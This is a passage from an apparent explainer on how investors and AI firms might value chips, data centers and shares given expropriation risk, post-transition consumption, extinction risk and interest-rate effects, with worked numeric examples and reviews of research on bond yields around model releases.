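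Data center owners face a more local version of the problem. Candidates of both parties had spent more than $35 million on advertisements opposing data centers by August 2026, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*. Two Democrats running for statewide office in Texas promised to work towards repealing a 2015 law that gives very large data centers 20 years of tax breaks. A firm that has already built there can't move the building, so losing the tax break would be a smaller version of the jump from 21 to 60 percent.

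### Taking over the whole company

Schneier and Sanders's August 2026 essay, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposes that the government take over the companies if investors give up on them. Most people who discuss nationalizing AI developers imagine it happening because AI has become too powerful or too profitable to leave in private hands. Schneier and Sanders instead think the companies may never make money, because models lose their value within months and free competitors are only a few months behind. They want the government to turn the research side into something like the national laboratories and run the computing like a water or electricity utility, without generous payouts to executives or investors.

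This threatens investors much less than a seizure after success would. In the $100 project, losing the $20 left after a failure lowers the expected payment from $110 to $95, while the 50 percent tax on gains lowers it to $75. Shareholders in a failed company usually get little anyway. When the government rescued General Motors in 2009, it ended up with about 61 percent of the new company, and the old shareholders got essentially nothing. Unless the government kept paying the computing bills, lenders and cloud suppliers would have more to lose from such a plan, since they would otherwise divide up whatever was left.

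Schneier and Sanders also mention, without endorsing it, a proposal that would affect companies that succeed: the government would seize part of their stock for a national investment fund. A firm that expected to give up 20 percent of its shares for nothing would have to treat the seizure as a 20 percent tax, with the government bearing none of the costs.

### What owners would get back

The US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property. Porcaro gives the example of a company with 100 million shares priced at $2. Taking all of them would cost about $200 million, while taking 51 percent would cost $102 million and still give the government control. Shareholders might argue that they were owed a higher price or that the president needed the approval of Congress. On the second point, they could cite the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling that President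 Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority.

The government could gain control of Anthropic for less than Porcaro's example suggests by taking just two special shares. One lets a trust appoint most of the board, the other gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, and neither carries a claim on the company's profits. Porcaro thinks the price would be above zero, because control is worth something, but possibly far below the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic hopes to go public. Ordinary shareholders would keep their shares and might struggle to win damages, since the company has already told them that its directors may put its mission ahead of their returns. Porcaro calls the approach fairly novel, and a court might reject it. Engineers might also leave, and the government would then control much less than it wanted. The founders' share will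 eventually expire, but thezvi expects that to happen well after the date when Anthropic expects transformative AI.

Paying owners the full market price would not preserve the case for investing more, either. Suppose the chips will certainly be worth $300 after the transition, which makes them worth $192 today. If everyone knows that the government will buy them at the market price on the eve of the transition, no private owner will ever receive the $300, so the market price can't include it. The price falls to $100, the value of the chips' ordinary earnings. If the purchase is only half likely, the price is $160. Courts try to ignore changes in value caused by the government's own plan, but that would be hard if fear of the purchase had lowered the price for years. Owners would still receive the market price, and a firm could still safely buy a marginal batch of chips, but it would have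 no reason to buy more because the transition is near.

When the US government took over the railroads in December 1917, it paid the owners a rent based on their average income over the three years to June 1917, which left out any later gain. It returned the lines in 1920. An AI developer paid its average income over the last three years would get very little, since most developers have lost money in all three.

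Taxes and regulation are a bigger gap in a firm's legal protection. American courts have very rarely treated a tax as a taking, so a government that wanted most of a firm's profits could tax them away without paying compensation.

### Why a government might hold back

Governments need the firms as well. A government that seized a developer would need its engineers to stay, and a government that wants new data centers next year has a reason to leave this year's owners their profits. But governments depend less on any single firm. By June the Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on one supplier. Governments' need for the firms may also weaken as the transition approaches, because once AI can design chips and do research by itself, a government loses less by scaring off future private investors. Short timelines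 therefore bring expropriation closer and make it more likely to benefit the government.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes a way to make promises to investors harder to break. One or more AI companies would sell shares to people and governments all over the world, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. The US government would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalize the companies, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell their shares. The companies would use the legal devices that multinationals already use against expropriation. They would also place some of their data centers abroad, where other governments could seize them as a last resort if the US broke its promises.

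The main protection against nationalization is political. If pension funds, foreign states and influential Americans all own shares, many powerful people lose money when a government takes the company. Wide ownership may also reduce demand for nationalization. Bostrom estimates that global stock ownership, though unequal, is more equal than ownership of a project held solely by Americans would be. He calls this ownership model very imperfect but thinks it is close enough to present arrangements to be feasible even if AGI arrives soon.

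Congress can repeal an earlier Congress's law, and one president's pledge doesn't bind the next. Parts of the plan could also work against each other. Large foreign stakes and foreign data centers might make a nervous government more eager to step in. Bostrom's example allows some shares to carry 1,000 votes, and he suggests giving them to founders, although he would prefer both votes and profits to be spread widely. If Porcaro is right, concentrating the votes makes control easier to seize. The host government would also keep its power to block products or halt development on safety grounds, so the model offers protection against seizure and special taxes but little against the kind of control that Anthropic faced in 2026.

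### How much anyone knows about the odds

Government control without ownership is the only form of control that AI developers have already experienced at full strength, so a firm should treat it as likely to happen again. thezvi's *Anthropic and the Department of War* reports that, before Anthropic's dispute with the department came to a head, prediction markets gave a 16 percent chance that the department would label the company a supply-chain risk and a 23 percent chance that it would use the Defense Production Act. The department did apply the label. One case can't show that the markets were wrong, since events with a 16 percent chance do happen, but it suggests that a firm shouldn't ignore a risk because the odds look low.

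Government stakes have a short record, and the one in Intel was in a struggling company that wanted public money. Special taxes on AI profits have drawn proposals and warnings, but there are no past cases. The takeover of a thriving American technology company has no close precedent in peacetime, and the oil takeovers happened in countries with weaker courts. The chain of odds at the start of this question includes a 20 percent guess that governments will let AI investors keep enough, and that guess covers stakes, taxes and takeovers together.

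A firm can do better by calculating how likely a loss would have to be to change its decision. If the $100 batch of chips would be worth $300 after the transition, the chance of losing it without compensation has to exceed two in three for the purchase to lose money on average. If the batch would be worth $150, the chance only has to exceed one in three.

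## What a dollar is worth after the transition

Suppose the $100 batch of chips is worth $300 after the transition, and neither rivals nor the government take any of it. The $300 changes nothing for an owner who already has everything money can buy, but it pays for a few weeks of food if the owner has lost a job and has no savings. The last factor in *W*, the worth of a dollar, measures this difference. It can make a payoff the owner receives in full nearly irrelevant, or several times more important than its size suggests.

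### How consumption changes the value of a dollar

A dollar counts for less with an investor who has grown richer, and γ, the investor's risk aversion, sets how much less:

**worth of a dollar = (consumption after / consumption before)^(−γ)**

When a person's consumption rises by 1 percent, an extra dollar becomes worth about 1 percent less to them if their γ is 1, and about 2 percent less if it is 2. A higher γ also means more caution about risk. Someone with a γ of 1 would be indifferent to a coin flip that permanently doubles or halves their consumption, while someone with a γ of 2 would accept a guaranteed 20 percent cut to avoid it.

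| Consumption after the transition | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as high | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Down by a quarter | 1.33 | 1.78 | 3.16 |
| Halved | 2 | 4 | 16 |

If consumption rises tenfold and γ is 2, the chips' $300 counts as only $3. An asset would have to return 100 times its price, after competition and taxes, for *W* to reach 1. If γ is 1, ten times its price would be enough.

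Suppose the asset's payoff grows along with the economy, and both the payoff and the investor's consumption rise tenfold. At a γ of 1, *W* is 10 × 0.1 = 1, so a nearer transition makes no difference to a marginal project. At a γ of 2, *W* is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and if both had risen a hundredfold it would be 0.01. In that case, a larger boom makes the asset worth less unless its payoff grows much faster than the investor's consumption.

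Average consumption is a poor guide to what a dollar is worth when the outcomes differ widely. Suppose consumption is equally likely to rise tenfold or to halve, and γ is 2. On average it rises to 5.25 times its old level, for which the formula gives 0.04. But a dollar is worth 0.01 in the good outcome and 4 in the bad one, or about 2 on average. An asset that pays $10 in the good outcome and nothing in the bad one is worth 5 cents, while one that pays $1 only in the bad outcome is worth $2.

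### Outcomes in which no payoff matters

The transition changes the stochastic discount factor by changing what a dollar is worth. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that this factor could be exactly zero after human extinction, because no investor would be left to value a payout, or in a post-scarcity economy, because people who can consume without limit don't need one.

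Finance theory normally rules out giving a possible outcome zero weight, because an asset that paid only in that outcome would then be free and investors would rush to take it. But nobody would want a share that pays only after extinction, so the argument fails there.

If every transition ended this way, *W* would be 0 however profitable the chips were. At a 30 percent arrival rate, the batch would be worth $54 today, the same as if a rival had made it obsolete. Few people are certain of extinction. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. If a quarter of transitions ended in extinction and the batch were worth $300 in the rest, it would be worth $158 today, compared with $192 if there were no such risk. An owner who considers only the money would still buy the chips, but that doesn't justify taking such a risk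 with other people's lives.

A chance of extinction also doesn't change the relative price of two investments that pay at the same time. Suppose one asset promises $100 in ten years and another will pay $200 on average at the same date. Adding a 20 percent chance that nobody survives until then lowers both prices by a fifth, so the ratio between them stays the same. Andrews and Farboodi infer that if the price of one asset changes relative to another that pays on the same date, the cause can't be a change in the chance that money becomes worthless. The newsletter writer thezvi makes a similar point in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writing that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's stock and its bonds "perform identically".

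The timing of payments does matter, for the same reason that a worthless aftermath hurt the building more than the chips.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have told investors

OpenAI wrote its doubts about money into its investors' contracts. The operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, the company in which investors held their stakes, advised them to treat an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". That advice may be more recent than the first contracts, because OpenAI (2019) doesn't quote it in the announcement of its profit-making arm. The announcement does say that investor and employee paperwork began with "big purple boxes", and that everyone who signed accepted that the company's mission came first, even if it cost them some or all of their financial stake.

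The same document warned that investors could lose their money, that the company might never make a profit, and that it could spend all its cash on research. Those are ordinary investment risks. The sentence about money covers a more unusual one, that investors could be paid but the money wouldn't matter. heise also read that sentence as a warning about what happens if the company succeeds.

The warning was still in the agreement in September 2025, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. At that time, OpenAI's board could also decide when the company had reached AGI, a decision that would end Microsoft's existing licenses to OpenAI's technology. That clause could have cost an investor far more than the donation sentence, because it would have ended a source of income just as the technology succeeded.

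Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept the warning when it switched to ordinary shares in October 2025. The company confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026 (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*) and said it had not decided when to list.

Some of the company's later language fits the old warning quite well. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the chair's announcement of the new structure, says that the nonprofit now has a path to major resources "before AGI arrives", including a stake then worth about $130 billion. A charity that is unsure what money will do after AGI has good reason to want it beforehand, but it would also have to sell some of the shares before AGI arrives.

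The donation warning is weak evidence about the future of money. OpenAI gave up little by including it, it protected the company against disappointed investors, and people invested anyway. But it suggests that at least some of the company's founders took the possibility seriously enough to put it in a legal document.

Anthropic's warning of existential risk concerns survival rather than abundance. According to Boston 25 News, its prospectus ties the danger to weak safeguards and oversight, and particularly to systems that people misuse, weaponize or allow to act with great autonomy. Nolan reports that Anthropic also acknowledges the concern exists "within our organization". Before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had raised the question of how the company's lawyers would handle such a risk factor. thezvi thinks the lawyers said as little as possible about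 it and tried hard to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

Investors still bought Anthropic's shares. The company sold 980 million at $83 each in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at just over $97, on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan's (2026) *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

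Buyers may have taken the warning seriously and still paid this price. If they thought there was a 20 percent chance of extinction before the company paid them anything, they would have paid $97 for a share they considered worth $121 without that risk. The price shows, however, that they expected money and ownership to matter in many possible futures.

### Why a dollar of capital might be worth more

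Rudolf Laine (2024), in *Capital, AGI, and human ambition*, argues that money will buy results far more easily after AGI than it does today, contrary to the common view that it won't matter. Today, a rich person or company that wants something difficult done needs talented people, who are scarce, hard to recognize and often unwilling to work for money alone. In his view, AI that can do the same work and that its owners can copy at will removes this obstacle.

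The same AI removes most people's main source of income and influence. Employers and governments that no longer need people's work have less reason to pay them or look after them. Laine thinks existing owners would then keep their advantage, and people without capital would lose the chance to rise by talent and effort. He later stressed that by capital he meant factories and data centers as well as money, and that he worried more about people's position in society than about who gets rich. His essay is therefore a weaker guide to buying shares than some readers thought.

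Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel make the economic case in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). The economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past, because machines needed workers. As owners added machines, workers became scarcer relative to machines and their wages rose, while the return on each additional machine fell.

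If AI and robots can do all the work, owners can add machines without needing anyone to run them, so the return on machines stays high and the share of income that goes to owners approaches 100 percent. People who start with more wealth and save more of it then pull further ahead. Ordinary savers also struggle to invest in private AI companies that are open to wealthy investors. Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, which countries would have to impose together to keep owners from moving their wealth abroad.

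The worth-of-a-dollar formula shows what follows for investment. Consider a worker who earns $50,000 a year in wages and $2,000 in dividends from AI shares, and a founder who lives entirely on $1 million of dividends from the same company. Both spend everything they receive and have a γ of 2. The transition cuts the worker's wages to $20,000 and triples all the dividends:

| | Consumption before | Consumption after | Worth of a dollar | *W* of a share |
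|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | $52,000 | $26,000 | 4 | 12 |
| Founder | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

The same share is worth 36 times as much to the worker as to the founder. If the transition is nearer, the worker gains from every extra share owned beforehand, while the founder would do better to sell some.

Trade between them would narrow the gap, but the worker can't easily buy enough shares. With $15,000 of dividends instead of $2,000, the worker would consume $65,000 both before and after, so a dollar would keep its ordinary worth. At a dividend yield of 2 percent, that takes $750,000 of shares, which few people on that wage could afford.

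### AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) turns this argument into a model of share prices. A typical household can buy listed shares but not the private stakes of founders and early investors. Each year there is a small chance of a sudden leap in AI. In Chen's main example, the leap raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 percent less. Dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level at listed AI companies and to 1.2 times at other companies.

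Chen sets γ at 4, so a dollar after the leap is worth 3.16 ordinary dollars to the household. The AI dividend is then worth 3.2 × 3.16, or about 10 times its old value. If the household's consumption had instead grown by 50 percent along with the economy, a dollar would be worth 0.2 ordinary dollars and the same dividend would be worth 0.63 times its old value. The AI companies do equally well in both cases, so whether a nearer leap makes the shares more or less attractive depends on what happens to the buyer's other income.

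In the model, with a 1 percent chance of a leap each year and no risk of extinction, AI shares cost about 27 times their yearly dividend and other shares about 13 times. Without any chance of a leap, both would cost about 9.5 times their dividend. If half of all leaps ended in extinction, AI shares would cost about 14 times their dividend and other shares about 10 times, because the shares would insure households against fewer of the outcomes they fear.

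Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, discloses that an AI system generated nearly all of the paper. He wrote the specification and a set of tests, chose the best of five drafts and corrected a handful of errors by hand. The third proposition is that a household unable to insure itself may prefer to block AI even when a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. Chen writes in his preface that this proposition is wrong as written, because he should have asked for extinction risk to be left out of that part, and that the checking agents missed the error. The share prices above don't depend on it.

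The model's assumptions are more doubtful than its algebra. If each leap cut the household's consumption by 40 percent instead of 25, AI shares would have no finite price in the model, which suggests that a γ of 4 combined with repeated leaps makes the household value insurance implausibly highly. High prices for AI shares don't confirm the model, since buyers who expected large profits would also push them up. And wealthy households, who own most listed shares, depend far less on wages than the household in the model.

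Chen's argument is strongest where ordinary people can't buy stakes in private AI companies, and Anthropic's listing has begun to change this. But the company sold the public a stake of only about 5 percent, so most of the gains from a leap in AI would still go to founders, staff and earlier investors.

### Objections to the case for owning capital

*Capital in the 22nd Century* drew criticism for its forecast of wages and its assumption that ownership lasts. In *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) argued that people will still want things from other people, and that abundance on this scale would leave most people with plenty even if a few owned far more. If he is right, the worker's consumption rises and the worth of a dollar falls below 1. If the worker's total consumption doubled, a dollar would be worth 0.25 and the tripled dividend 3 × 0.25 = 0.75,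 so the transition would give the worker no reason to buy more shares.

Government support would weaken the case in a similar way. Suppose the government taxes away half of the tripled dividends and pays the worker enough to keep consumption at $52,000. The worker's share then has a *W* of 1.5 instead of 12. Most of the fall comes from the payments, because a worker who can count on them needs the dividends less. Chen's model gives some reason to expect such transfers, since after explosive growth even a very wasteful program could replace what households had lost.

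Scarce goods make the picture less extreme for rich investors. Machines can make more clothes and software, but not more land in central Paris. Suppose people always spend half their budget on things machines can make and half on homes in places that can't grow. If the supply of machine-made goods rises tenfold, consumption of the two together rises only about 3.2 times. At a γ of 2, a dollar's worth of that mixture then counts for 0.1, instead of the 0.01 it would count for if everything had become ten times more plentiful. But the chip owner's income, measured in that mixture, also rises only 3.2 times when output rises tenfold, because machine-made goods have become cheap compared with homes. *W* is therefore about 0.32, compared with 0.1 if everything had become ten times more plentiful. That is still too low to favor investing more.

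Status is even scarcer, because one person can rise in rank only if someone else falls. Suppose an investor cares only about having a large share of the world's wealth, and that wealth grows tenfold. A dollar then buys a tenth of the share it used to, just as if γ were 1, and an asset that also grows tenfold keeps a *W* of 1. Competitive billionaires may therefore have more reason to invest for the transition than people who mainly want comfort. Because land and rank remain scarce, abundance alone seems unlikely to reduce the worth of a dollar to exactly zero, though extinction could.

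Ownership might not survive if humans lose control of AI. *Dos Capital* (2026), thezvi's reply to the essay, objects that the essay assumes people stay in charge and property rights hold. A share is a legal claim, and it is worth nothing if the systems or people in power have no need to honor it. Laine's reasoning about workers also applies to shareholders. A state that no longer depends on workers has little need for passive shareholders, who contribute no labor and nothing else that it couldn't take.

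If there were a 90 percent chance that ownership failed, the *W* of the worker with no other income would fall from 12 to 1.2, so the shares would still be worth buying. The founder's *W* was already below 1, so doubts about property wouldn't change the founder's decision. These doubts matter most to investors between the two, such as a professional with some savings whose income might fall or rise slightly. If that person's consumption didn't change, the tripled dividend would give a *W* of 3, and a two-in-three chance of losing the shares would reduce it to 1.

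### Whose valuation a manager should use

Suppose a project costs $100 million, and investors would pay $150 million today for its future payments. The manager expects money to mean little after the transition and values those payments at only $30 million. If the manager rejects the project, shareholders miss out on a $50 million gain. If the firm builds it, a shareholder who agrees with the manager can sell at the higher price and spend the proceeds while spending still matters. A shareholder who fears losing a job and wants the later income can keep the shares. Economists call this principle Fisher separation, after Irving Fisher. When owners can trade freely, the firm should maximize its market value and let them decide when to consume.

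The argument applies only to the worth of a dollar. A developer's managers may know that a new chip will arrive late, or know from internal tests that a model is much better than the public thinks. They should use such knowledge when estimating expected payments, because the market hasn't had a chance to price it. They have no comparable advantage in judging how much shareholders will need the money.

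A manager can't look up the market's price for a dollar after the transition. An AI company's share price combines investors' views about the transition's date, the company's profits, future taxes and the worth of a dollar, so a rise could come from any of them. Andrews and Farboodi study government bonds to avoid this problem, since a bond's payments are fixed, and find that long-term yields fell around major model releases. But a bond pays the same amount in every possible future, so its price reflects the average worth of a dollar across all of them. A manager who applies a private discount for the worth of a dollar to a share price that already includes one would count it twice.

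Some owners can't trade freely. A family that owns a grocery chain can't sell a few percent of it each year at a fair price, and a founder may have promised not to sell for some time. The formula applies directly to these owners, using their own consumption. If the founder in the example above can't sell, a project that pays three times its cost only after the transition has a *W* of 0.33, even if outside investors would pay more for it. A firm with such owners might sensibly invest less than a listed competitor with the same technology and the same view of when the transition will come.

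Market prices are least reliable about extinction, because nobody can collect on a correct bet that it will happen. Investors who think the market underestimates the risk can spend more now or borrow, but with no later profit to gain, they put little pressure on prices. Still, a manager who is more worried than the market has no financial reason to depart from market prices, since shareholders with the same fear can sell. The reason to refuse a project that makes a catastrophe more likely is the harm to everyone else, which share prices don't include.

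## The cost of capital while the transition is awaited

The earlier examples assumed that the server, the chips and the building each had to earn 10 percent, whatever anyone believed about the transition. That is reasonable when one firm holds an unusual belief. If most savers and lenders come to share that belief, the cost of capital changes for grocery chains as well as AI developers.

### Why savers might demand more

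People save so that they can spend later. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save, and someone who expects to be dead has none. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that both expectations therefore raise real interest rates, the rates that remain after inflation. With fewer people willing to lend and more wanting to borrow, the rate has to rise until the two sides match. The simplest version of the argument is a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

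*r* = ρ + *g*/σ

Here ρ measures impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how readily people shift spending between years when the interest rate changes. In simple models 1/σ equals γ, the risk aversion that determined the worth of a dollar. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 1 percent a year gives a real rate of 2 percent, roughly what rich countries have now. Growth of 30 percent, the paper's threshold for a successful transition, gives a rate of 31 percent, or 61 percent if γ is 2. A yearly risk of extinction works like extra impatience, so a 5 percent risk adds about 5 percentage points to the rate.

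But uncertainty lowers the rate, because people who can't tell whether they will be rich or poor save more to be safe. If growth is normally distributed, the rate falls by Var/(2σ²), where Var is the variance of growth. Suppose expected growth rises from 1 to 3 percent a year and its standard deviation rises from zero to 20 percent. The extra growth adds 2 percentage points to the rate and the uncertainty subtracts 2, so the rate stays at 2 percent.

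Chow and colleagues give two other reasons why faster growth could fail to raise interest rates. If people care only about how much they consume compared with everyone else, they have no reason to save less when everyone's consumption grows equally. The same is true if AI keeps inventing new things worth buying, so that an extra dollar stays as useful as before. Neither exception applies to the risk of extinction.

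Firms also put upward pressure on interest rates, because they need money to build. In a 2026 speech that Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) quote, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr expected rates to rise because business investment in AI would be strong and households that foresaw higher wages would save less.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds where governments issue them. They also estimated real rates using surveys covering 89 countries, subtracting professional forecasters' ten-year inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields and adjusting for the risk of government default. Real rates were higher where and when forecasters expected faster growth. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version of the paper again finds that medium-term real rates rise with both expected and realized growth.

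Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative link between growth and real interest rates. Chow and colleagues attribute much of this to short horizons, because when a central bank raises rates, growth slows for a year or two, which hides the long-run pattern. They also criticize the usual practice of estimating expected inflation from past inflation. Their data are good evidence for the direction of the effect but weak evidence for its size at 30 percent growth, because no country in the sample has ever expected growth near that rate.

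### Counting the transition once

The Ramsey rule describes steady growth. For a transition that arrives all at once on an unknown date, the method that valued the chips also gives the interest rate. Let *r* be the return on a short, safe loan if no transition were possible, and let *m* be the worth of a dollar afterwards relative to today. The loan repays $1 tomorrow. With probability λ*dt* the transition comes first, and that dollar counts for only *m*. The loan is therefore worth

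(1 − *r* *dt*) × [λ*dt* × *m* + (1 − λ*dt*) × 1]

Without the terms that vanish as the day shrinks, this is 1 − [*r* + λ(1 − *m*)]*dt*, so lenders ask for a yearly return of

***r* + λ(1 − *m*)**

The table shows the result if the safe rate would otherwise be 2 percent:

| Worth of a dollar afterwards (*m*) | Safe rate, λ = 5% | Safe rate, λ = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (money is useless) | 7% | 32% |
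| 0.25 | 5.75% | 24.5% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | −3% | −28% |

If savers expect the transition to make them poorer, they will pay to store wealth, as in the last row. The *m* in the formula is an average over all the ways the transition might go, so hopes of abundance and fears of unemployment can cancel out. If they do, the safe rate stays at 2 percent no matter how near the transition is.

A firm that borrows at the higher rate and also multiplies its post-transition profits by *m* counts the same effect twice. In the example of the $100 batch of chips, λ is 30 percent, *m* is 0.25, and the chips will bring their owner $600 after the transition. Multiplying the $600 by *m* gives their post-transition worth, *W*, of $150. The required return is 10 percent before allowing for the transition, and λ(1 − *m*) adds 22.5 points, so the market rate is 32.5 percent.

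| Method | Calculation | Value of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% rate, later profits marked down | (35 + 0.3 × 150) / (0.10 + 0.25 + 0.30) | $123 |
| 32.5% rate, arrival rate cut to λ*m* | (35 + 0.075 × 600) / (0.325 + 0.25 + 0.075) | $123 |
| 32.5% rate, later profits marked down | (35 + 0.3 × 150) / (0.325 + 0.25 + 0.30) | $91 |

The first two methods agree, and the firm should buy. The third counts the effect twice, and the firm turns down a good investment.

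Dropping the markdown isn't enough to fix the third method. With the 32.5 percent rate, the full 30 percent arrival rate and no markdown, the chips appear to be worth $246. The market rate reflects a safe dollar, which is paid whether or not the transition has happened, while most of the chips' value arrives only after the transition, when a dollar counts for a quarter as much. A firm that starts from the market rate therefore has to treat the transition as less likely than it is, by using 7.5 percent instead of 30 percent in both places where λ appears.

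Double counting would be a small mistake at present. The asset manager State Street puts the yield on ten-year inflation-linked Treasury bonds at about 1.9 percent in April 2026. If 1 point of that would exist without expectations of transformative AI, and *m* is 0.25, the remaining 0.9 points correspond to an arrival rate of 1.2 percent. A manager who believes the rate is 30 percent should then subtract 0.9 points from the firm's 10 percent required return before applying the formula, which raises the value of the chips from $123 to $125. Double counting will matter more if lenders come to share the manager's view.

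### What bond markets have done

The same ten-year real yield was about −1.1 percent in mid-2021 and has since risen by three points. Most of that rise can be explained without AI, since the Federal Reserve raised rates sharply in 2022 and 2023 to bring down inflation. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* reports that professional forecasters have raised their forecast of ten-year productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.8 percent since 2023, and that the long-run real rate implied by their answers has risen from about 1.0 to 1.7 percent. Robeco's *Divergent* reports that when the Clark Center (2026) surveyed economists in February 2026, nearly 60 percent expected the AI boom to have a negligible effect over the next two years on the neutral real rate, the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy.

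When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument in January 2023, they concluded that either markets were right that transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly wrong and anyone could profit by betting that real rates would rise. The formula allows a third possibility, that investors expect a transition fairly soon but disagree about whether it will make them rich or poor.

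Andrews and Farboodi studied how interest rates move around AI news by tracking Treasury yields for 30 trading days before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, which is plausible because some outsiders get early access to new models.

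They then sorted the releases by whether the forecast date for general AI moved closer or further away on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. The date moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. Yields fell clearly around the first group and showed no detectable change around the second. The Ramsey rule predicts the opposite if faster AI means faster growth.

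With so few releases, the fall could be a coincidence, so the study tested for this in several ways. One test drew random dates 5,000 times, with the same number in each year as the real releases. The random dates produced a change as large as the real one about 4 percent of the time in a window of 15 trading days either side, after a correction for looking at many bonds at once, and 13 percent of the time in the 30-day window. Another test shifted all the release dates together by up to 199 trading days against the bond data, keeping the spacing between them, and gave 8 percent for the shorter window and 15 percent for the longer one. For the 17 releases that brought the forecast closer, the corresponding figures were 0.7 and 4 percent in the first test and 3 and 12 percent in the second.

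The evidence that yields fall in the weeks around a release is fairly strong, but the evidence that they stay down is weaker. Dropping any one, two or three releases didn't reverse the result, nor did controlling for market volatility, the tone of the news and surprises in economic data. But 16 of the 30 dates fall in 2025, when the windows overlap heavily, and all the tests rely on the assumption that nothing else that moves bonds tends to happen at the same time.

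The size of the effect is also hard to believe if one typical household sets bond prices. On that assumption, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or else lowered the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the total is about 1.5 points for growth or 2.9 points for the yearly chance. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and turn to other explanations.

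One explanation is that the people who buy bonds are not the people who will gain from AI. Workers who fear for their jobs want safe savings, so they bid up bonds even if the economy as a whole grows faster. The economist Caleb Maresca has modeled this, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract. In his model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe rate falls to near zero. In another of his models, where people save to secure a share of the future economy, rates rise to 10 to 16 percent. A second explanation is that AI makes rich households richer, and they save more of what they gain, which raises demand for safe assets.

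A third explanation is that faster growth would bring in more tax revenue and make Treasury bonds safer, so their yields would fall even if nobody's plans for saving changed. Andrews and Farboodi find less support for this one. The cost of insuring US government debt against default hardly moved around the releases, and yields on the bonds of financially strong companies fell too. None of the explanations accounts for why yields fall after good news about AI progress but don't rise after bad news. The bad news may not have been very bad, since another Metaculus forecast, the chance of human-level AI before 2040, rose slightly on average even around the 13 disappointing releases.

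Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the exercise with 47 releases, 23 of them open-weight models. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 points around the typical closed release and rose by about 0.1 points around the typical open one, so the combined effect was close to zero. The model's quality, its distance from the frontier, the Metaculus forecast, and whether the developer was Chinese did not make a comparable difference.

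Björkegren suggests that investors may expect the gains from open models to go to different people, or expect firms to borrow more to run such models themselves. He also says that open and closed releases may have coincided with different market news. The difference in results between the two is uncertain, since Andrews and Farboodi report similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open.

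The disagreement matters for a firm because the effects of individual releases add up. According to Björkegren, an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study implied that the 2023 and 2024 releases together left long-term yields 1.5 points lower than they would otherwise have been. Cutting the required return by 1.5 points raises the value of the $100 building to $113, but if open releases cancel the effect, it is still worth $100.

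### An ordinary firm and the price of risk

A firm's cost of capital includes a premium for risk as well as the safe interest rate. The equity premium is the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds, and it can rise a great deal while bond yields barely move. Assuming a risk aversion of 3 and a σ of 1, Wachter and Wachter estimate that the chance of further AI booms raises the safe rate by about half a percentage point and the equity premium by about three points. The safe rate rises so little because expected growth and the uncertainty about it are both much higher in their model. Higher expected growth raises the safe rate, and greater uncertainty lowers it by nearly as much.

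Their calculation of how much to invest holds required returns fixed, so it leaves this effect out. Putting it back is simple, because in their model a firm's best capital stock is proportional to [Ω/(*r* + δ)]^1.5. The factor Ω is the boost from a possible boom, and it equals 1 for a firm with nothing to gain from AI. The table starts from a required return of 10 percent and no expected boom, and shows how the best capital stock changes if the return rises by half a point, or by the full 3.5 points:

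| Project | Required return up 0.5 points | Required return up 3.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firm's building (3% depreciation) | −6% | −30% |
| Ordinary firm's machinery (10%) | −4% | −21% |
| AI firm's chips (25%), 4% chance of a boom next year | +3% | −8% |
| AI firm's chips (25%), 50% chance of a boom next year | +74% | +54% |

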